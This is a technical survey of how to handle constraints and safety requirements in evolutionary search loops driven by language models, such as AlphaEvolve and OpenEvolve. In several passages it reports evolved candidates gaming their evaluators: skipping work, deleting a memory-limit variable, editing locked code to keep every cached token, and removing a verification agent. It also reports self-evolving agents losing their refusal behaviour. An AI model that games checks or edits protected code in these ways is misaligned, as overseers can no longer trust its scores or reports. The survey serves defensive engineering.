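# Handling constraints in evolutionary search driven by language models

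## Background on search loops and constraints

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled loosely on natural selection. An algorithm keeps a population of possible solutions, makes altered copies of some of them, scores the copies and keeps the better ones for the next round. Most practical problems also have rules that a solution must obey, whatever its score. Constraint handling is the branch of the field that deals with solutions that break these rules. Researchers developed its main methods for solutions written as strings of bits or lists of numbers, which the algorithm altered at random.

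A newer kind of search evolves programs, prompts or designs for AI agents, using a large language model to write the changes. Its constraints may include safety requirements, which a candidate must not violate however high it scores. For example, a coding agent may be required to leave its own tests and logs untouched. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *Evolution through Large Models* that a model trained on code could serve as the mutation operator, the component that turns an existing candidate into a new one.

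Three systems made the approach familiar. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) reported in *FunSearch* that Google DeepMind's system of that name evolved short Python functions and in some settings found the largest cap sets yet known (sets of grid points with no three on a line). Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole codebases. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, appeared six days later. Its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes a circle-packing result within 0.04% of AlphaEvolve's.

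These loops are now ordinary engineering tools. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. It has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026, according to an update to the product announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### One turn of the loop

In a search loop, a language model repeatedly proposes candidates, a program scores them, and the loop keeps some as material for the next proposals. A candidate is one program, prompt or agent design. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) illustrates one cycle of the loop with a teaching example small enough to follow in full.

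The task is online bin packing. Items arrive one at a time, each must go into a bin of capacity 10, and the aim is to use few bins. The candidate is a function that gives every open bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest. The starting program uses the first bin that has room, which one can write like this:

```python
def priority(item, rooms):
    return [-i if room >= item else float("-inf")
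            for i, room in enumerate(rooms)]
```

Here `rooms` lists the space left in each open bin, and minus infinity rules out a bin that is too full.

**Choosing parents.** The turn starts when the loop draws one or more parents from the archive, the stored population of candidates. A parent is a candidate that the model will be asked to change. The example has only one parent, but larger systems need a rule for choosing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, drew parents from the best fifth of the population, with probability proportional to score. AlphaEvolve can use separate sub-populations, or a method called MAP-Elites that keeps the best candidate for each combination of traits such as length and complexity.

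**Building the prompt.** Ordinary software then assembles the prompt. In the example, it contains a description of the problem, the permitted operations, the parent's code, the parent's score (22 bins, on instances where no method could use fewer than 19), and a remark that the first-fit rule leaves avoidable spare space. It also includes the constraints that the function may not import anything and must return one number per open bin. The prompt ends with an instruction to write one replacement function in a fixed output format.

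**Sampling the model.** The model receives this text and returns another, which contains a new function:

```python
def priority(item, rooms):
    return [item - room if room >= item else float("-inf")
            for room in rooms]
```

The child program puts each item in the bin with the least remaining space that can still hold it. Suppose an item of size 3 arrives when the open bins have 8 and 3 units left. The parent would put it in the first bin, while the child would put it in the second and fill that bin exactly.

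The loop's software extracts the function from the returned text, confirms that it is valid Python and rejects any import. It then runs the function in a restricted environment to check that it returns one number per bin. The quick checks come first, so the loop spends little time on malformed text. If a check fails, the tutorial's loop sends the error message back to the model for a limited number of further attempts, a procedure called bounded repair.

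The evaluator uses the new function to pack the test items into 19 bins. The loops maximise a score, so the score can be the negative of the number of bins. This turn raised it from −22 to −19.

**Updating the archive.** Here the child replaces its parent, and its code and score go into the next prompt. Other systems use different admission rules, and choosing a rule is already a choice about how to handle constraints. Zhang and colleagues gave invalid or unparsable output a score of zero, merged the new candidates with the old and kept the top scorers, so breaking a rule was treated as a poor result. AlphaEvolve's workflow, as described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), returns only top-ranked *correct* programs to the database, so an incorrect program is excluded whatever its score.

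A single decision to keep or discard a program matters more when a run has fewer iterations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists millions of model samples for FunSearch and thousands for AlphaEvolve, whose evaluations can last hours. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 much shorter runs, of 100 iterations each, on four open frameworks. The median line of descent from the starting program to the best one was six steps long on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. When the final program has so few ancestors, admitting one bad parent or discarding one promising one can shape the whole result.

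### The model call as a proposal distribution

Chacón Sartori and colleagues treat the model call as a proposal distribution, q(x'|r), which gives the probability of obtaining the new candidate x' given the full prompt r. The model samples fragments of text, and q describes the candidates that result after parsing and any repair. The notation holds the model version and sampling settings fixed, and it does not depend on the model understanding anything.

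The model's weights do not change from one call to the next, so what the search has found so far can affect the next candidate only through r. A parent's code, comments and score are in r, as are an error message from the last failure and the wording of the rules. Changing any of these changes the distribution of candidates.

Classical mutation is also a proposal distribution, but a much simpler one. It flips each bit with some small probability, or adds random noise to each number, by a rule the designer fixed in advance. The result depends on the parent's encoding and on chance, but not on the parent's score, what a given bit stands for, or why an earlier variant failed. The search gets its direction entirely from the selection that follows. A language model's output, by contrast, depends on the content of the text it is given.

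Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with a language model on a small bug-fixing task. They planted up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) in a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. A single mutation had to fix every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and with all five present it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. A model of only 300 million parameters, trained on code changes from GitHub, did fix all five. A model that has seen many such fixes is quite likely to make several coupled edits at once, which random mutation almost never does.

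The prose in a prompt can matter as much as the code. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry, and without hints it missed the best known size. When they ran the experiment again and told the system what size was possible, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that size. A bit-flipping operator could not have used this hint, because it was a sentence in the prompt and not part of any parent program.

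The same dependence on learned patterns narrows the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate programs in chains of 300 steps and accepted every valid result, so selection played no part. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations produced a program structure that the chain had already visited. A classical operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with a new random one, showed no comparable repetition. The effect held across prompts and model families, but the programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so the exact figures should not be applied to full-sized code. The result weakens any argument that variation alone will eventually return the search to programs that satisfy the constraints.

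A similar pattern appears in complete search loops that use selection. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during search were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted. Removing a rule-breaking line from one candidate is therefore weak evidence that the search has eliminated it.

### Scores, constraints and violation

Write x for a candidate and f(x) for its score. A constrained optimisation problem with m constraints is then:

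maximise f(x) subject to g_j(x) ≤ 0, for j = 1, …, m.

Each function g_j is zero or negative when the candidate meets constraint j, and positive when it does not. For example, if the time limit is two seconds, g is the running time in seconds minus two. A program that takes 2.5 seconds has g = 0.5, and one that takes 1.2 seconds has g = −0.8.

The total violation adds up the positive parts:

φ(x) = max(0, g_1(x)) + … + max(0, g_m(x)).

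A candidate is feasible if φ(x) = 0 and infeasible otherwise. The maximum with zero turns the −0.8 of the fast program into 0, so that spare time under one constraint cannot offset a violation of another. Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization*, present a version of this sum for minimisation as a popular choice and note that the literature has several others. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026), a recent optimiser for numerical problems, divides the sum by the number of constraints. None of these formulas determines how half a second of overrun compares with one deleted log file, so whoever writes the g_j has to decide that by choosing their scales.

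In a running loop, the value of φ comes from a check, which is the program, test or model that decides whether a candidate meets a constraint. The definition of φ refers to the actual violation, which a check may misjudge.

Hellwig and Beyer also distinguish relaxable from unrelaxable constraints, which matters a good deal for agents. Candidates may break a relaxable constraint during the search, so long as the final answer respects it. An unrelaxable constraint must hold for an evaluation to be meaningful. The inequality constraints in the standard benchmarks are relaxable: the algorithm can evaluate an infeasible list of numbers and learn from it, losing only a little computing time. Much of the classical methods' track record comes from such problems. With agents, an evaluation can be unsafe, meaning that running it does harm. If an agent deletes real logs during its test run, rejecting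 the agent afterwards does not restore them.

Putting a language model into the search does not make feasibility easy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, list feasibility among the failure modes that their own experiments exposed. Evolutionary computation offers four main families of remedy:

- Penalty functions subtract from a candidate's score an amount that depends on its violation.
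- Repair alters an infeasible candidate in order to make it feasible.
- Feasibility-first selection places every feasible candidate above every infeasible one.
- Stochastic ranking, which Runarsson and Yao (2000) introduced in *Stochastic ranking for constrained evolutionary optimization*, lets chance decide whether a comparison that involves an infeasible candidate goes by score or by violation.

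The categories of constraint-handling methods overlap. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists stochastic ranking both among the penalty methods and among the methods that keep the score and constraint violation separate.

### Six candidates

The families are easiest to compare when they all have to rank the same population. The six candidates below are invented for that purpose.

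| Candidate | Score f | Violation φ | Feasible? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | yes |
| B | 96 | 0 | yes |
| C | 108 | 0.02 | no |
| D | 130 | 0.30 | no |
| E | 500 | 0.99 | no |
| F | 60 | 0.01 | no |

If f is speed and φ is the share of the required work that a program leaves out, then E scores well by skipping almost the whole task. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind, in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup. A search that selected programs only by f would keep E and build on it. A is the right answer if the search has to stop now. C is harder to judge because it beats A by eight points and violates the constraint only slightly, and a small edit might make it satisfy the constraint without losing the gain.

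Much of classical constraint handling is about whether to keep candidates like C and D as starting points. A blind mutation operator, which cannot read the candidates, can use them only in this way. If D stays in the population, its children begin near D, but neither its score nor the reason it is infeasible affects how they differ from it. In a loop with a language model, D enters the prompt as readable code, often with its score, and also serves as an example of how to score 130. We therefore ask whether each family of methods assumes a blind operator, and what changes when the operator can read.

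## Turning a safety requirement into a constraint a program can check

The table listed a value of φ for each of the six candidates. In a real search loop, someone has to produce that value, and it is not obvious what to measure for a rule such as "leave the tests alone". The type of constraint determines which methods can handle it.

### A taxonomy of constraints

Le Digabel and Wild (2015) sort constraints by four distinctions in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*. They wrote for engineers who optimise designs by running resource-intensive simulations, which is similar to a search loop that has to run each candidate to score it.

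A constraint is *quantifiable* if one can measure how far a candidate is within the limit, how far it is beyond it, or both. A spending limit is quantifiable, but a toxicity limit is not if the simulator only flags that the level was reached, without recording when or by how much.

A constraint is *relaxable* if the results are still meaningful when it is violated. A weight limit is relaxable because a design that exceeds it still has a valid simulated performance. A ban on negative pumping rates is not relaxable if the groundwater simulator can only model extraction, because the simulator can't produce valid results for negative rates.

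An *a priori* constraint is one that a program can check without running the simulation. For example, it can check a ban on imports by inspecting the code. A limit on power consumption is usually *simulation-based*, because the program has to run the simulation to measure the consumption.

Finally, a constraint is *known* if the problem statement contains it, and *hidden* otherwise. For example, if the objective takes the logarithm of x but the problem statement omits the requirement that x be positive, a violation shows up only as an unexplained crash.

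Four distinctions would allow sixteen classes, but Le Digabel and Wild keep nine. Hidden constraints form a single class because nobody can quantify or check in advance a rule that nobody has stated, and a violation would go unnoticed if the results always stayed meaningful.

A constraint's class depends on how a builder implements the rule as well as on what the rule requires. One of Le Digabel and Wild's examples is a program that must finish within ten seconds. If the system kills the program at ten seconds, the builder can measure how far under the limit a fast program finished, but not how far over it a slow one would have run.

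"Relaxable" also needs care with agents, because its definition covers whether the results are meaningful, not whether getting them does harm. An agent that sends private data to an outside server may still return a valid benchmark score, so the taxonomy would class a ban on sending the data as relaxable. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, put rules against such unsafe evaluations in a separate class called safety constraints, and limit how many failures the search may have, often to zero. A violation by an agent is therefore tolerable during the search only if the score stays meaningful and the run does no harm.

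### Five requirements on a coding agent

The table applies these distinctions to a loop that evolves a coding agent.

| Requirement | Is there a meaningful φ? | Is a small violation tolerable during the search? | Who or what can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave tests and logs untouched | No, only yes or no | No | A script that compares the files with protected copies |
| Use only permitted network addresses | Hardly: a count of requests says little about harm | Only if the request is blocked | A network gateway outside the agent |
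| Stay under a cost ceiling | Yes, in dollars | Yes, up to a spending cut-off | A meter outside the agent |
| Report results truthfully | For figures, in part; for prose, no | Yes, if nothing relies on the report | A script for figures; a person or judge model for prose |
| Refuse harmful requests at least as often as the starting agent | Yes, the fall in the refusal rate, with sampling error | Only within a stated margin, and in isolation | A fixed set of requests and a judge |

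**Tests and logs.** A script can compare every protected file with a copy that the agent cannot reach. The number of changed lines is a poor φ, because changing one expected value can make a failing test pass, while reformatting a whole file may change hundreds of lines and have no effect. The constraint on changing tests is unrelaxable in the strict sense, because the score no longer measures the same thing once the tests have changed. Deleting a log may leave the score valid, but it destroys evidence that other checks need.

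*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) shows one way to handle the requirement in a running loop. The agent's instructions tell it to stay inside its workspace and leave the benchmark and scoring unchanged. The loop restores those instructions at every iteration, and scripts check the task files for leaked answers and verify that the scoring is intact. These steps don't require measuring how much tampering took place.

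A scan of the candidate's code finds network addresses written out in full, but it can miss one that the agent assembles while running. A gateway that carries all the agent's traffic can compare each request with a list of permitted addresses. It can also count forbidden requests, but the count is a poor measure of harm, because one request may send out an entire codebase while fifty may be retries of a single harmless download. If the gateway blocks forbidden requests as well as recording them, the data stays inside and the rest of the run may still be usable. Whether a violation is tolerable can therefore depend on how the rule is implemented.

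**Cost.** This requirement fits the classical methods best. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, put cost and time into the number by which their loop chose the next agent to build on:

U = 0.5·s + 0.25·(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25·(1 − min(1, t/300))

Here s is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c the cost in dollars per problem, and t the time in seconds. The loop cancelled a run after 300 seconds and halved its U. Over the experiment the average cost per problem stayed between $1.58 and $2.70.

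This formula favors cheap agents but doesn't impose a cost ceiling. A gain of 0.1 in the benchmark score adds 0.05 to U, enough to offset another $2 per problem. The cost term is flat above $10, so it has the same value at $11 and $50. A ceiling needs its own constraint, g = c − 10. The system also has to let runs continue past the limit. If it stops every run at exactly $10, φ is the same for runs that would have gone slightly over and runs that would have gone far over. Stopping at $15 instead would keep φ graded for the first $5 of overspending.

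A script can check whether an agent's report is truthful when the evaluator has its own record of the same facts. If the agent reports that 48 of 50 tests passed and the evaluator recorded 41, the script can detect the discrepancy and calculate its size. It can't check a claim such as "the remaining failures are unrelated to my change", which requires a person or a judge model to look at the code. The script may also miss omissions. If the loop takes scores only from the evaluator, a false report doesn't make the score invalid. False reports still matter in the final agent, because its users may have only the report to rely on.

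The size of a numerical error is also an incomplete measure of dishonesty. Reporting one more passed test than the true count may be a counting mistake, or it may hide a failure on the one test that matters.

The requirement on **refusals** does have a natural φ. If the starting agent refuses a share r₀ of a fixed set of harmful requests and the candidate refuses a share r, then φ = max(0, r₀ − r). *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports such a change in a coding agent that collected strategies from its own past work. After three rounds on ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful coding requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, which gives φ = 0.45. The share of requests on which the attack succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so a φ based on successful attacks would be only 0.20. The builder has to choose between the two, and the wording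 of this requirement suggests using the φ based on refusals.

A decline in safety will not show up in the score. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that build up a library of skills. Evolution made them more useful on ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 settings and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17.

Sampling error complicates the comparison. With 200 test requests and a true refusal rate of 95%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A candidate as cautious as the starting agent will score below the starting agent nearly half the time by chance. The builder must therefore either allow a margin, which means accepting some real decline, or run more test requests.

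### What the methods need from φ

Most of the classical methods use φ to decide which rule-breaking candidates to keep. The six candidates show what happens when the check returns only yes or no.

A simple penalty might subtract 1,000φ from the score. With the original graded values, C then scores 88, F 50, D −170 and E −490. C, the near miss, ranks just behind the feasible candidates A (100) and B (96), and E, which skipped almost all the work, ranks last.

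Now let φ be 1 for every infeasible candidate. The penalty subtracts the same amount from C, D, E and F, so they are ordered by score alone, with E first. E ranks below A only if the penalty is more than 400, which puts C below −292, so no penalty size can exclude E and keep C competitive.

The other methods lose the same information. An ε-level method treats a candidate as feasible if φ is at most ε, and usually lowers ε during the search. If φ can only be 0 or 1, any ε below 1 admits no infeasible candidates, and ε = 1 admits them all. Stochastic ranking sometimes compares two candidates by violation, and C and E would then tie. Feasibility-first selection can still rank A above E, but it can't rank infeasible candidates by how close they are to meeting the constraint. Outright rejection is the only approach that loses nothing, because it uses only whether a candidate is feasible.

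Some optimisation software already divides constraints this way. Le Digabel and Wild describe the NOMAD package, which uses its "progressive barrier", a tolerance that tightens during the search, only for constraints that are quantifiable, relaxable and simulation-based. For most others it uses an "extreme barrier", which in effect gives any violating point an infinitely bad score.

A lower value of a graded φ must also mean that the candidate has come closer to obeying the rule. This is automatic in a numerical benchmark, where φ comes from a formula that the candidate cannot alter. For an agent, φ comes from logs, tests or a judge, and a candidate may lower φ without behaving any better. For example, if φ is the number of violations in a log, an agent can lower it by logging less.

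### Counting failed tests or asking for a grade

The obvious fix for a yes-or-no check is to split it into many small checks and count the failures. Most of the evidence on partial credit comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights based on rewards. A search loop doesn't change the weights, so the size of any effect may not carry over, but designers in both settings have to decide how much credit to give a partly correct program.

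*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) argues for rewarding a program by the fraction of tests it passes, so a program that passes 4 of 16 tests receives a reward of 0.25. The paper's reason is that a largely correct program that fails a few edge cases contains useful information, which a reward of zero would discard.

*Agnostics* (2025) gave a small model a reward of 1 for programs that passed every test and a partial reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but produced wrong output. The partial reward was supposed to indicate progress towards a solution. However, its average rose faster than that of the full reward, and some of the resulting programs ignored the problem and printed "0", which was enough to earn the partial reward.

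Other results are mixed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared giving half credit for each of two constraints with giving credit only for meeting both. Requiring both sometimes taught them faster, but half credit could succeed where requiring both failed if one constraint was much easier to meet at the start. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), rewarding each passed test instead of only a full pass made a negligible difference to how much models eventually cheated, so partial credit does not reliably prevent or cause cheating.

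A more direct example comes from *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems that used a search loop to evolve a team of software-writing agents. The evaluator counted failures of coordination, memory and verification, and gave a score of 1/(1 + number of failures). Two versions of the search raised the team's success rate from 40% to 47% and 53%. A third version could also change which agents were on the team, and it removed the one that did the verification. There were then no verification failures to count, and the success rate dropped to 30%.

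Whether the number of failed tests measures a candidate's distance from compliance depends on which tests were written. Suppose a suite of 20 tests has one for deleted logs and twelve for output format. An agent that deletes its logs fails 5% of the suite, and one that formats its output badly fails 60%. Adding more format tests would lower the first percentage further. The refusal rate is a better measure because its test requests can be a sample of one kind of request, so failing more of them means failing more often.

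A judge model's grade from 0 to 10 records the judge's reaction to the material it receives, some of which the candidate wrote. The grade has no unit, so there is no reason to think that the step from 8 to 7 equals the step from 3 to 2, or that either can be added to a cost overrun in dollars. Judges also make errors, and selection can favour candidates that benefit from them. In one test, Shao and colleagues used a judge model to assess whether an agent intended something unsafe, and a separate fixed rule to record whether it completed the unsafe act. A builder could likewise use the grade to choose which candidates a person should inspect, and leave the decision to a yes-or-no rule wherever one exists.

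Cheng and colleagues recommend using smooth scores and giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, so that the search can reuse the good ideas in them. This advice suits harmless violations like their examples, a syntax error and a program that ran too long. If tampering with tests were scored this way, an agent that altered two tests would get a better score than one that altered three, even though neither result can be trusted.

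### The constraint nobody wrote down

A program can check a safety rule only if someone has thought of the rule. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) calls the hidden constraint the worst kind, because it essentially means dealing with faulty software. In a search loop, the software may work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing, with no crash to show that a constraint is missing.

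One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks involved a mixture-of-experts model, a language model made of many sub-networks, called experts, only some of which process any given piece of text. Heavily used experts need several copies, or replicas, on different processors. The candidate program decided how many replicas each expert should have and where to put them. Its score averaged how evenly its plan spread the work across the processors and how quickly it produced that plan.

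The search achieved a high load balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The evaluator accepted this plan, although a system that followed it would have lost most of the model. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must receive at least one replica.

Once written, this rule was easy to check. A program can read the plan and count the experts without a replica, which gives a graded φ. However, the rule closes only the gap that the researchers had seen, and does not by itself ensure that each replica receives the work intended for it.

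Many unwritten constraints concern properties that the starting program preserves even though the specification doesn't require them. In another of the study's tasks, sending data between cloud regions at low cost, a candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out part of the data. The specification for a third task, reordering a table so that a language model could process it faster, had a suitable rule that let the program change the order of the rows and fields but not which ones were included.

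A builder can look for such rules before the first run by listing what the starting agent leaves constant. For a coding agent, the list might include the number of tests executed. If the starting agent's runs execute 200 tests and a candidate reports a perfect result after executing 40, comparing the two counts will catch it, even if nobody thought to forbid skipping tests.

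## Preventing violations before a candidate runs

Selection can reject a candidate only after the loop has run it. By then the run has used computing time, and any harm from an unsafe evaluation has occurred. Before choosing how to rank candidates that break a rule, a builder should work out which violations the loop can make impossible.

### Operators that produce only feasible offspring

A long-standing way to prevent violations in evolutionary computation is to choose a representation and operators that cannot produce an infeasible candidate. The textbook example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city exactly once. Suppose a candidate is a list of five cities, ABCDE. A mutation that replaces one city with a random one breaks the rule unless it picks the same city again. For example, replacing C with A gives ABADE, which visits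 A twice and misses C. A mutation that swaps two cities always gives another valid tour.

Combining two parents takes more care. If the operator cuts ABCDE and CEBAD after the second city and joins the start of the first to the end of the second, the child is ABBAD, which misses C and E. A simple form of order crossover keeps AB from the first parent and adds the missing cities in the order in which the second parent visits them, which gives the valid tour ABCED.

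With such an operator, the proposal distribution q(x'|r) gives every infeasible candidate a probability of zero, as long as the parents are feasible. The search needs no penalty and never evaluates an invalid tour. However, the designer must first find a representation in which the rule always holds. This is easy for "visit each city once", but no obvious representation ensures that every agent reports its results truthfully.

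A language model gives no such guarantee by itself. Telling the model to leave the tests alone makes it less likely to edit them, but the probability rarely falls to zero, and a loop calls the model many times. If one proposal in 500 touches a protected file, a run of 1,500 proposals has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A guarantee has to come from the ordinary software that parses the model's output, which can refuse any change it does not recognise as permitted.

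### Frozen regions and small edits

The most common counterpart to a feasibility-preserving operator is the frozen code region. In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, the builder marks the code that the search may change with the comments EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, and everything outside them should stay the same. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the model receives only the editable block by default, but Google recommends including the surrounding code in the prompt when the task needs complex structural reasoning. The same reference advises moving data pipelines and heavy validation code out of the candidate's files and into the evaluator, because long stretches of fixed code use up the model's attention. The move also improves safety, because an edit to the candidate cannot change a file outside it.

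Software can also place the markers. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes a pipeline, built on OpenEvolve, for algorithms that divide a map into regions. Its formatter put the markers around the partitioning loop, the merging stage and their helper functions, and left the data loading, the metrics and the code that runs each dataset outside. According to the paper, this placement makes it safe to mutate the algorithm without breaking the parts that the evaluator relies on, but that holds only if edits stay inside the markers.

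The format of the model's answer matters too. A loop can ask the model to rewrite the whole file, or to return a small edit that names a passage to find and the text to put in its place. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and more subtle. (Reward hacking means scoring highly by breaking the intent of the task in a way the evaluation does not catch; a candidate that does so is an exploit.)

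In one task, the candidate assigned language models to graphics processors (GPUs), each with limited memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The new program caught the error from the missing variable and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. The data-transfer candidate that cut its apparent cost by 90% by skipping data also came from a full rewrite, although the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path through the network.

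Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and moving to full rewrites only when the search needs more structural variety. Before allowing full rewrites, the builder should remove any code the search doesn't need to change. The paper favours restricting edits because code outside the editable region stays correct by construction, and because a cap on the number of changed lines keeps a child close to its parent, much as some reinforcement learning methods penalise large changes to a model in a single update.

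For safety requirements, the location of an edit matters much more than its size. A limit on changed lines would not have stopped the model from deleting the memory-limit variable, because deleting one variable is a small edit. Keeping the variable outside the code the model could edit would have prevented the deletion, however many lines the model changed. The two cases show how full rewrites enable exploits, but they are not enough to estimate how many exploits switching to small edits would prevent.

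Small edits create another problem because software has to find where each one belongs. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested this on configuration files for systems that deploy changes automatically. Models often gave wrong line numbers for edits whose content was right. A program that strictly followed the line numbers produced the correct result for only 2.7% of edits. One that ignored the numbers and located each passage by its content reached 67.5% and misapplied none. A more lenient program silently misapplied 14–20%. In a search loop, a misapplied edit could change protected code even when the model had proposed a permitted change.

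In the paper's alternative, the model proposes only a change to a field, and ordinary software writes the edit or refuses it. This constrained output format is the method most similar to the swap operator, since the model chooses among changes the software can already make. The software refused correctly in every category of adversarial test except one. When a field's value was an alias, a pointer to a value defined elsewhere in the file, the software changed the line with the original definition instead of refusing.

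A builder can also restrict the model as it writes by blocking any next token that would break a given grammar. This guarantees the form of the output, such as a single function with the right arguments, but not what the function does.

### The cache-eviction study

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe in unusual detail what happened when a loop relied on markers that no software enforced. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in the key-value cache. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the entries for some tokens. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve such policies.

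Each candidate had one function that scored the importance of each token and another that selected the tokens to keep. The evaluator ran a language model with the compressed cache on RULER, a set of tests that mostly require finding facts hidden in long texts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7 with the full cache. When the project's published policy discarded 88% of the cache, the model scored 84.6, which was 14 points higher than with the best existing method in the same comparison.

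**The missing slice.** In a series of four runs of 500 iterations each, two runs reported programs that scored 95.6. This was suspiciously close to the score without compression, so the researchers looked at which tokens the programs kept. Both programs kept 100% of them. The cause was a small change to the last line of the selection function:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # keeps the k best tokens
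return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # keeps every token
```

`argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, ordered so that the k highest-scoring come last. For four tokens with scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 and k = 2, it may return positions 0, 2, 3, 1 (counting from zero), and the slice `[-k:]` takes the last two, 3 and 1. Without the slice, the policy returns all four. The evaluator treated the returned list as the tokens to keep and did not check its length, so a policy that discarded nothing received the score of an uncompressed model.

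The researchers restored the slice, added the length check and retested both programs with 88% of the cache discarded. The programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The search had rated the two policies as equal because the exploit hid this gap of 41 points. The exploit would also have stopped the search from improving the policies, because the importance scores have no effect on the result if the program keeps every token.

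**The edit to locked code.** For later runs, the researchers narrowed the editable block to the scoring expression, which left the selection function outside the markers. They also added a note in the code explaining what the markers were for. They started three runs of 1,500 iterations, each needing about seven days on one processor. One finished, and the other two stalled before saving anything.

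At iteration 1073, the best program in that run combined the same three measures of attention as the published policy, with different weights. It scored 90.70 with 83% of the cache discarded, about half a point below the published policy's 91.2. The search had started from a very different set of measures, and none of the earlier 500-iteration runs from that set had reached this combination. At iteration 1264, a new program took first place with a score of 95.61. A mutation had rewritten the locked selection function and dropped the slice again. The search discarded the valid program from iteration 1073, and anyone who took only the final best program would have received the exploit. The researchers later reported the valid program as the result of the run.

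Earlier in the same run, another mutation had edited code outside the markers, cutting a locked data structure from 22 fields to five. The program from iteration 1073 came from a lineage in which the locked code had survived by accident.

Poudel and colleagues traced the problem to OpenEvolve version 0.5.1. Its default prompt asked for improvements and explained the edit format, but did not mention the comments that mark the editable block. The function that applied the edits did not check whether they fell inside that block, and nothing else in the loop enforced the markers. This also weakens Cheng and colleagues' case for small edits, which assumes that code outside the block cannot change. A builder who switches to small edits in a tool like this one still needs to add a check that they stay inside the block.

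The researchers propose three fixes:

1. The function that applies edits should reject any edit whose target lies outside an editable block. This takes about ten lines of code.
2. The prompt should mention the markers and state that the loop will discard edits outside them.
3. The evaluator should detect degenerate outputs, such as a list of the wrong length or one that includes every token.

Only the edit check makes changes to locked code impossible. It would have stopped the exploit at iteration 1264, but not the earlier ones, when the selection function was not locked. The evaluator's check would have caught all of them. The sentence in the prompt only affects how likely the model is to propose such changes, although it may reduce the number of model calls spent on rejected edits.

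The corrected evaluator for policies that select individual tokens requires the number of positions to equal the budget, with every position inside the text and none repeated. It treats output that breaks these rules as invalid instead of giving it a low score. As with the expert-placement plan that ignored 97% of the experts, the rule was easy to write once someone had seen the exploit. A builder can find some of these rules earlier by giving the evaluator a candidate that does nothing useful. Google Cloud recommends running the evaluator on deliberately broken functions before the search starts. For cache eviction, an obvious test is a policy that keeps every token, which would have exposed the missing length check before the first mutation.

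The long run used a fairly small model with its reasoning turned off. Poudel and colleagues expect a stronger reasoning model to be more likely to respect an unenforced rule, but did not test this. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more, which is a reason not to rely on that expectation. One completed run is too few to estimate how often a search will find such a gap, but the gap exists regardless of the number of runs because the software always lacked the check.

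A narrower output format could have prevented both failures. In the run that produced the published policy, evolution changed only two of three weights, from 0.60 and 0.25 to 0.55 and 0.30, and gained about 0.2 points. A loop that asked the model only for the three weights could have found this policy, and its output could not have removed a slice from another function. Such a search could never have found a new measure of attention, but a smaller editable region doesn't always make the search worse. When the researchers narrowed the block to the scoring expression and listed the available measures there, a 500-iteration run adopted one of the three useful measures for the first time.

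### Static checks and staged evaluation

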